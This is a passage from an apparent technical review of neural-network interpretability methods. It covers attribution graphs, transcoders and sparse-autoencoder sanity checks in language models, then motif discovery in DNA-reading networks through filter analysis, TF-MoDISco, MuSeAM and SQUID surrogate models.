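Freezing attention leaves some of the most interesting steps out of the graph. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

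Error terms leave another gap because they have effects but are themselves unexplained. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to the request.

The graph also leaves out inactive features. By comparing prompts about familiar and unfamiliar people, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. If the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person, it may matter most that these features stayed off. Finding them through such comparisons requires knowing roughly what to look for.

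### Connections that hold for every prompt

Interference makes it difficult to use the fixed connection strengths instead of studying prompts one at a time. All features share the residual stream, so their vectors overlap. Two features that are never active on the same text can therefore have a strong connection, which has no effect on the model's behaviour. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

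Ameisen and colleagues filter out interference by multiplying each connection by the source feature's average activation, with each token weighted by the target feature's activation. In the example with A, B and C, suppose C has activation 4 on one token and 2 on another, and A has activations 3 and 1 on the same tokens. The weighted average for A is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 6 = 2.33, so the original connection of 2 from A to C becomes 2 × 2.33 = 4.67. If B is never active when C is, its adjusted connection to C is 0.

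For the game feature, this ordering put many more interpretable connections near the top. But it can't distinguish interference from suppression. B's connection to C is negative, so B could be why C is off, and the adjusted figure would still be 0. Some connections with tiny original weights also became important, so the result depends heavily on the text used to compute the averages.

Restricting the features to a narrow subject works better. Among the features active on two-digit additions, most of the unadjusted connections made sense. For example, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features that promote numbers ending in 5. A general claim about weights is therefore easier to support when the researcher has first limited the inputs it covers.

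### WeightLens and CircuitLens

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested how many features can be described from the weights alone. Their method, WeightLens, starts with the tokens that score unusually high on a feature's encoder vector. It then finds earlier features whose connection strength to this one is at least three standard deviations from the average, a cutoff meant to exclude interference, and adds the tokens that describe them. Last, it runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

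The last step still runs the model, but the method needs no collection of texts and no language model to write the descriptions. It found descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of the transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the rest presumably depend on context, so no list of tokens can describe them. In Gemma and Llama, these were most common in the middle layers.

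The researchers compared the Gemma descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate a feature most. Another language model did the scoring:

| What the test measures | Result for WeightLens |
|---|---|
| Clarity: can a language model use the description to write text that activates the feature? | generally higher |
| Responsiveness: does the feature activate more on matching text than on random text? | generally higher |
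| Purity: does the feature activate mainly on matching text? | lower |
| Faithfulness: does strengthening the feature change the output as described? | low for both methods |

The lower purity suggests that some lists of tokens were correct but incomplete. A feature may activate on a listed word and also on a pattern of several words that WeightLens can't find. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that when WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the activation-based description also tended to be poor.

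CircuitLens describes features that depend on context, and it needs a dataset. For each text that activates a feature, it finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention and hides the rest. It also finds which words the feature helped to produce afterwards. It then groups texts in which similar features and attention heads contributed, and a language model describes each group separately.

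One feature in layer 21 of Gemma shows the benefit. It is active on the word "on" and certain verbs, which explains little, but it mainly helps the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Another feature, in layer 12, is active on names and objects with no obvious theme. The contributing tokens, such as "the", "this" and "former", show that it responds to things the text refers back to or marks as definite.

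CircuitLens used 24 million tokens of text to produce descriptions that were competitive with, and sometimes better than, activation-based descriptions from 2.3 billion tokens. It scored highest with the larger dataset. Adding the tokens from WeightLens made the results less dependent on the choice of text.

### Features in networks that learned nothing

A readable feature may come from the text rather than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained token vectors.

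A language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to try to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped at most layers. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low.

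A random network can score well because a given word always enters it as the same vector. The vector for "small", for example, leaves a recognisable trace in later layers, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. Only trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

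So the test is much stronger evidence against the average score than against the autoencoders themselves. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find only what a random network also contains. They also cite two earlier results, one for one-layer language models and one for models that play chess, in which trained and random networks were easier to tell apart. The experiments didn't include transcoders, but they raise an awkward question for WeightLens, because it best describes features that respond to particular tokens in any context, as many features of random networks do.

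Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In some versions, they fixed the encoder or decoder at its random starting values. In another, each decoder vector could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They report these scores on real activations:

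| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version with restricted movement, the vectors can still move substantially from their random starting points. A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it, which is a large similarity in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the versions with a fixed encoder or decoder, the other half was still trained. The results therefore show that learning a large part of the dictionary barely changes the scores on these measures, but they do not show that full training adds nothing.

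Their experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because the true features were known. They combined 3,200 features in 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time, and made some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while another recovered just 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

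### Fidelity and training cost in 2026

*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for cross-layer transcoders. It reports that the transcoders reproduced about 75% of the variation in the MLP outputs of both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a moderate match. In the GPT-2 run, this share peaked early and then fell as the sparsity penalty increased.

Training on eight H100 processors took 5 hours and 4 minutes for GPT-2 and 17 hours and 35 minutes for Llama, or about 41 and 141 processor-hours. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated 210 H100-hours for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 2 million features, and 3,844 for a 9-billion-parameter one with 5 million. The second estimate is 18 times the first, for a model 4.5 times as large, because the number of features and the amount of training text also increase. A sparse autoencoder for a single layer takes less computation to train.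 Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs in about 12 hours each on one A100, an older processor.

Replacing many layers at once is also difficult outside language models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 targeted MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. The resulting images kept the overall composition and object placement, but differed from the originals in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

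Explaining only what further training changed is a smaller task. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) keeps the base model's MLP layers and fits a transcoder to the difference between their outputs and those of the further-trained model. This leaves the base layers themselves unexplained.

Researchers who don't want to write their own tracing software can use circuit-tracer, an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. It is also available through the website Neuronpedia.

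## Both routes applied to networks that read DNA

Researchers who interpret networks that read DNA have something close to an independent list of the features a network should have learned. Such a list is rarely available for image or language models. Proteins called transcription factors raise or lower the activity of genes by binding to DNA, and each prefers sequences that fit a particular pattern, called a motif. Public databases hold hundreds of known motifs, so researchers can check whether the patterns they find in a network are ones that proteins recognise.

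The networks take a stretch of DNA and predict a laboratory measurement, such as whether a given protein binds there, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, or how strongly it activates a gene. DNA is a string of nucleotides, written with the letters A, C, G and T. The networks receive each letter as four numbers, one per input channel. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), G becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and T becomes (0, 0, 0, 1).

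### Turning a filter into a motif

A first-layer filter has four weights for each position it covers. Only one channel is 1 at any position, so the filter picks out one weight per position and adds them up. Each weight is therefore the score for finding a certain letter in a certain place. Take a filter that covers three positions:

```
      position 1   position 2   position 3
A         -1            2           -1
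C         -1           -1            1
G          2           -1           -1
T         -1           -1            1
```

The weights favour a G, then an A, then either C or T. On the sequence TGACGAA, the filter gives these outputs:

| Letters covered | Sum of weights | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| TGA | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| GAC | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| ACG | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| CGA | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
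| GAA | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 3 |

*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* traces this way of reading first-layer weights as motifs to a network called DeepBind. In *Sequence-to-function deep learning frameworks for engineered riboregulators*, Valeri, Collins and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a network that reads RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. They drew its ten filters as sequence logos, in which taller letters mark stronger preferences. To see which patterns recurred, they trained the network 20 times and counted the three-letter patterns in the filters. "CCC" appeared almost 2.5 times as often as expected by chance.

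Other researchers build the motif from the sequences that activate a filter most. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) slide each filter across every test sequence and find its highest activation. If this is at least 70% of the filter's maximum possible activation, they cut out the letters the filter covers there. They then line up these pieces and calculate how often each letter occurs at each position.

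In the example, the maximum is 5 and the cutoff is 3.5, so GAC and GAT pass but GAA does not. If the test sequences contribute three copies of GAC and one of GAT, the motif has C in the last position 75% of the time and T 25% of the time, even though the weights score C and T equally. The alignment method uses activations as well as weights, so its motif partly reflects which sequences are in the test set.

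### Why good networks can have unreadable filters

A network can detect a motif even if no single filter learns all of it. Koo and Eddy illustrate this with one filter that detects GTG and another that detects CAC. A second-layer filter can combine them to recognise CACGTG, GTGCAC, or the two halves with three other letters between them, provided that its input preserves where each half occurred. Max-pooling removes some of this information, because it keeps only the highest activation in each window. With a window of 3 positions, the second layer can distinguish the three arrangements, but with a window of 20 it can't.

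They therefore expected the first layer to learn whole motifs only when later layers can't assemble motifs from parts. To test this, they implanted known motifs for 12 transcription factors in 25,000 random sequences, each 200 letters long, and trained networks to recognise which were present. The networks had 30 first-layer filters, each covering 19 positions, and differed in how much pooling followed the first layer. They trained a second set of networks on real human DNA.

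In the table, a score of 1 means the network ranks every sequence with a given motif above every sequence without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns show how many filters resembled any motif in the JASPAR database, and how many resembled one relevant to the task.

| Pooling window | Score, artificial DNA | Match any motif, artificial DNA | Match a relevant motif, artificial DNA | Match a relevant motif, real DNA |
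|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.972 | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 1% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% | 75% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% | 74% |

The networks with windows of 1 and 25 performed equally well on the artificial DNA. Almost all the first-layer filters matched an implanted motif in the network with a window of 25, but almost none did in the network with a window of 1. That network assembled its motifs in the second layer, where 85% of the filters matched. When Koo and Eddy added another layer before any pooling, the whole motifs moved to the third layer.

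Filter size mattered less. With a pooling window of 25, filters covering only 9 positions still matched relevant motifs over 90% of the time, although they learned only part of the longer ones. With a window of 4, almost none of them matched. A network with filters covering 3 positions performed well with little pooling, but with a window of 50 its score fell to about 0.65 because it could not recognise a whole motif in either layer.

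Another experiment kept the pooling window at 2 but reduced the second-layer filters from 5 positions to 1, so they couldn't combine neighbouring parts. Three quarters of the first-layer filters then matched an implanted motif. Pooling is therefore only one way to get the first layer to learn whole motifs.

The two columns for artificial DNA also show a weakness in database matching. With a window of 4, 45% of the filters matched something in the database, but only 13% matched a motif that the researchers had implanted. A match therefore doesn't prove that the filter detects something relevant, and on real DNA nobody knows the full list of relevant motifs.

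Making the filters readable slightly lowered the score on real DNA, from 0.918 without pooling to 0.903 with a pooling window of 25. Increasing the number of first-layer filters from 30 to 120 raised it to 0.920. Koo and Eddy think having only 30 filters had limited how many patterns the network could recognise.

### One motif in several filters

In *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, Pei, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained two versions of a larger network, DeepFun, on thousands of measurements from human tissues and cells. In each version, 36 to 38% of the 300 first-layer filters matched a known motif, often only partly, and several matched the motif of the same protein, CTCF.

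They say that some of the unmatched filters may detect new motifs. But DeepFun pools over only three positions after its first layer, so Koo and Eddy's results suggest that many of these filters instead detect parts of known motifs.

Unmatched filters can still matter to the predictions. Pei and colleagues silenced the filters one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average, and many of the filters with the largest effects had no match in the database. The experiment also offered a way to check the matches without relying on the shape of the motif. Silencing one filter that matched the transcription factor HNF4G had more effect in tissues where the HNF4G gene was more active, with a correlation of 0.66.

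If a motif is spread over several filters or layers, researchers can start from the whole network's predictions instead. They first calculate an attribution map, which gives each letter in a sequence an importance score. In silico mutagenesis does this by changing one letter at a time and recording how the prediction changes, so it requires only queries to the network. Saliency maps use the gradient of the prediction, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference sequence, so both require access to the network's internals.

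TF-MoDISco then looks for patterns that recur across many attribution maps. According to the *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018), it adds up the scores in a sliding window and extracts the segments with the largest totals, which it calls seqlets. For example, if seven letters have scores of 0.1, 0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.1, the three-letter windows add up to 1.0, 2.0, 2.8, 1.9 and 0.9, and the method keeps the segment around the window that totals 2.8. When two seqlets overlap by more than half, it keeps the higher-scoring one. It then groups the seqlets by the prediction tasks they affect, clusters and aligns similar ones, and averages each cluster into a motif.

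TF-MoDISco groups pieces of DNA that mattered to the output, whereas Babaiee and colleagues clustered the filters themselves in image networks. TF-MoDISco can therefore recover a motif that no single filter detects. But it doesn't locate the motif in the weights, and its results depend on the sequences, the attribution method and several cutoffs.

*A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) compares these clusters with motifs learned by filters in a network designed to be readable. It measures how closely each set resembles the relevant known motifs, how many motifs are duplicates, and how many have no relevant match. These three measures are better than a single match rate, because a method could score well on resemblance by producing hundreds of overlapping motifs.

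### Filters that are motifs by design

Park, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts*, avoid the conversion step by forcing each filter to be a motif from the start. If X(i, j) is the trainable number for letter j at position i, the filter uses the probability

T(i, j) = exp(α X(i, j)) / (sum of exp(α X(i, k)) over the four letters k)

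where α controls how sharply the probabilities favour the largest number. The score of a piece of DNA is the sum over its positions of

ln(T(i, j) / B(j))

where B(j) is how common the letter is in human DNA overall, 0.295 for A and T and 0.205 for C and G. A positive score means that the motif explains the piece better than chance does.

For the three-position filter with α = 1, the formula gives G a probability of 0.87 in the first position, A 0.87 in the second, and C and T 0.44 each in the third. GAC then scores 3.29, GAT 2.93 and GAA 0.93. GAC scores slightly higher than GAT because C is rarer than T, so finding a C is stronger evidence for the motif.

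Park and colleagues used these filters in a network called MuSeAM and trained it on 2,440 human sequences whose effect on gene activity had been measured in liver cells. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with the measurements, compared with 0.42 for the best ordinary convolutional network they found. They don't expect such filters to outperform ordinary ones on every data set.

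The best version of MuSeAM had a single layer of 512 filters. For each filter, it takes the highest score in the sequence, multiplies it by an output weight and adds up the results. A positive output weight means the motif raises gene activity, and a negative one means the motif lowers it. The filters with the largest positive weights matched known activators such as FOS and HNF1A, and those with the most negative weights matched repressors such as SMAD2 and HES1.

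Park and colleagues also report that 506 of the 512 filters matched a known motif. By itself, this figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Koo and Eddy found many irrelevant matches. The agreement between the output weights and the proteins' known roles is more convincing, but it covers only the most extreme filters. The motifs may be sharp partly because of α. Park and colleagues tried values from 100 to 140. At these values, a difference of 0.02 between two entries of X makes one letter at least seven times as probable as the other.

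### A surrogate fitted to 100,000 mutated sequences

The indirect route doesn't depend on how a network divides a motif among its filters. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID, which follows the usual surrogate procedure with queries and a surrogate model chosen to suit DNA.

SQUID imitates laboratory experiments in which biologists measure the effects of thousands to millions of mutated sequences in parallel (Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2022, *MAVE-NN*). The MAVE-NN software fits models to such measurements, and SQUID uses it to fit a model to the network's predictions instead.

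For each sequence of interest, Seitz and colleagues usually generate 100,000 variants in which every letter has a 10% chance of mutating. A seven-letter binding site stays intact in about 48% of them, since 0.9 to the power of 7 is 0.48. Any particular change, such as A to G at one position, occurs in about 3,300 variants, and any particular pair of changes in only about 110.

The surrogate has three parts. The simplest version of the first part gives every letter at every position a coefficient θ and adds up those that apply:

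φ = θ₀ + θ(1, letter 1) + θ(2, letter 2) + …

A more detailed version adds a coefficient for every pair of letters at every pair of positions. The second part is a curve g, built from 50 S-shaped functions, that converts φ into the most likely network output. The third part describes how widely the actual outputs scatter around the curve, which can vary with the output level. SQUID fits all three parts together, but the explanation comes from the θ coefficients.

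The curve matters because a single mutation can make a binding site fail. Suppose a network outputs 3 for an intact site and 0 for a site with either or both of two mutations.

| Mutations | Network | Linear surrogate | Surrogate with a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| first only | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| second only | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| both | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

The linear surrogate underestimates the effect of each mutation, at −1.5 instead of −3. The surrogate in the last column subtracts 3 from φ for each mutation, then applies a curve that turns negative values into 0.

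The network responded in much this way to mutations in a site for the protein AP-1. Almost any two mutations in the site's seven letters, TGAGTCA, reduced the prediction nearly to the background level. For one example sequence, the R-squared between surrogate and network was 0.58 with a linear formula and 0.86 with the curve.

The third part of the surrogate calls for some caution. A laboratory measurement contains random error, but a trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same sequence. The surrogate's "noise" is therefore real network behaviour that φ and the curve can't express. Some of it may be meaningless irregularities left by training, as Seitz and colleagues argue, but some may be biology that the chosen formula leaves out.

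### Motifs recovered by both routes

To compare SQUID with attribution methods, Seitz and colleagues found 50 places in the genome with the same binding site, made a map for each, and measured how far each map was from the average of the 50. For AP-1, SQUID's maps varied less than those from in silico mutagenesis, saliency maps and two versions of LIME. For other transcription factors, SQUID's maps were also generally more consistent than those from the usual attribution methods in three networks, trained on human, fly and mouse data.

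As with LIME's stability scores, consistency alone doesn't prove the maps are correct. One version of LIME varied less because it set most coefficients to zero, so the researchers adjusted the comparison. The researchers also chose the 50 sites partly because an attribution method had already shown a strong motif there.

Another test compared a network's maps before and after 200 extra rounds of training. During those rounds, the network fitted its training data almost perfectly, while its performance on other data levelled off. SQUID's maps changed less than those from three attribution methods. This suggests that SQUID is less sensitive to the small irregularities that longer training adds, but its maps could also have changed less because it misses real changes in the network.

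Known motifs provide a better check. When Seitz and colleagues placed mutated binding sites in random DNA and queried BPNet, a network for mouse stem cells, the surrogates recovered the known motifs of all four proteins it covers. Both routes can therefore recover real motifs. The direct route finds all of a network's first-layer motifs at once, but only if the network is designed to learn whole motifs in that layer. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), a review, concludes that ordinary first-layer filters don't learn motifs reliably without strong constraints, such as large pooling windows. SQUID works with any design, but someone has to choose the sequence or binding site to mutate.

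### Effects of single mutations

Many disease-related mutations lie outside genes and may act by changing a binding site, so researchers want to predict what a single changed letter does. In MuSeAM, they can calculate this directly from the weights. Suppose the three-position filter has an output weight of 0.5 and its best match in a sequence is GAC. Changing the C to an A lowers the score from 3.29 to 0.93 and the prediction by 1.18, provided that no other filter is affected and no better match exists elsewhere. In a deeper network, the first-layer weights show only how a filter's output changes.

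Seitz and colleagues tested SQUID on laboratory measurements of nearly all possible single-letter changes in 15 disease-related stretches of human DNA. The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects.

| Network | Saliency maps | In silico mutagenesis | Surrogate without the curve | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
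| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The comparison with in silico mutagenesis is the most revealing, because that method gives exactly what the network predicts for each mutation. No surrogate can better describe how the network responds when one letter changes. SQUID's higher correlation means that its coefficients match the biology more closely than the network's own predictions do, so SQUID is more accurate about the biology but not more faithful to the network. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge this when they suggest that surrogates might improve the predictions of genomic networks.

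### Interactions between binding sites

In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) attribute DNA's control of genes to motifs, their arrangement and the surrounding sequence, so a list of motifs doesn't fully explain it. SQUID can measure some of these effects by adding the pair coefficients to its surrogate.

For 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites, the surrogates with pair coefficients matched the network better than those without. Mutations within the same site had positive interactions, because once the first mutation has disabled the site, a second lowers the prediction no further. Mutations in different sites had negative interactions, so losing both sites reduced the prediction by more than the two separate losses combined. This suggests that each site can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

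These interactions depend on the form of the surrogate. In the earlier example with outputs 3, 0, 0 and 0, a linear formula with an interaction of +3 and the formula with a curve and no interaction both fit all four cases exactly. Similarly, in a real sequence with three AP-1 sites, every pair of sites had a positive interaction of similar size without the curve, but adding the curve made some of the interactions negative. Seitz and colleagues attribute the uniform pattern to the network's output levelling off as sites are lost, which a linear formula can only represent as interactions. This explanation is plausible, and the curve improves the match with the network, but the result still relies on the assumption that one curve applies to every combination of mutations.

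They also placed sites for the proteins Nanog and Sox2 in random DNA and varied the distance between the sites from 0 to 32 letters. The strength of the interaction rose and fell in step with the turns of the DNA double helix. Because the background was random, this effect can't depend on one particular stretch of the genome.

The direct route could in principle find such effects in the second layer. In Koo and Eddy's example with GTG and CAC, the second-layer weights encode the order and spacing of the two parts. But heavy pooling, which makes the first layer readable, also removes the exact spacing. MuSeAM has no interactions to find, since it adds up the contributions of its motifs. TF-MoDISco starts from attribution maps, which usually give each letter a separate score and so don't show directly which pairs of letters depend on each other.

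### Cost and recent work

Reading filters takes less computation than running SQUID. In Koo and Eddy's artificial data, one pass over 5,000 test sequences produced a motif for every filter. SQUID needs 100,000 queries for each sequence it explains, whereas in silico mutagenesis needs 6,144 for a sequence of 2,048 letters, three for each letter. Seitz and colleagues therefore recommend SQUID for detailed study of selected sequences, not for the whole genome.

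Pair coefficients also limit the length of sequence a surrogate can cover. A sequence of 100 letters has 400 single-letter coefficients but 79,200 for pairs, and a sequence of 2,048 letters would have over 33 million for pairs. The researchers had difficulty fitting pairs in sequences longer than about 100 letters. Enformer reads 393,216 letters at a time, so a surrogate with pair coefficients covers only a tiny part of its input.

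One way to avoid most of these coefficients is to ask a narrower question. *PoolParty*, a 2026 paper about software for designing sets of DNA sequences, does this for SpliceAI, a network that predicts how cells cut and rejoin RNA. The researchers inserted competing cut sites of different strengths at different distances from an existing one, then fitted a surrogate to SpliceAI's predictions for the original site. The surrogate's inputs are the strength and position of the inserted site instead of thousands of separate letters.

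Researchers also apply newer interpretability methods from language models to networks that read DNA. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) lists sparse autoencoders among the tools for examining the internal computations of genomic transformers, and argues that the field often judges its interpretability methods by anecdote. This objection applies to both routes, because researchers can easily pick out a few familiar motifs from hundreds of filters or thousands of maps. It is harder for a method to recover motifs implanted in artificial DNA or to match measured mutation effects, and a method can pass one of these tests while failing the other.
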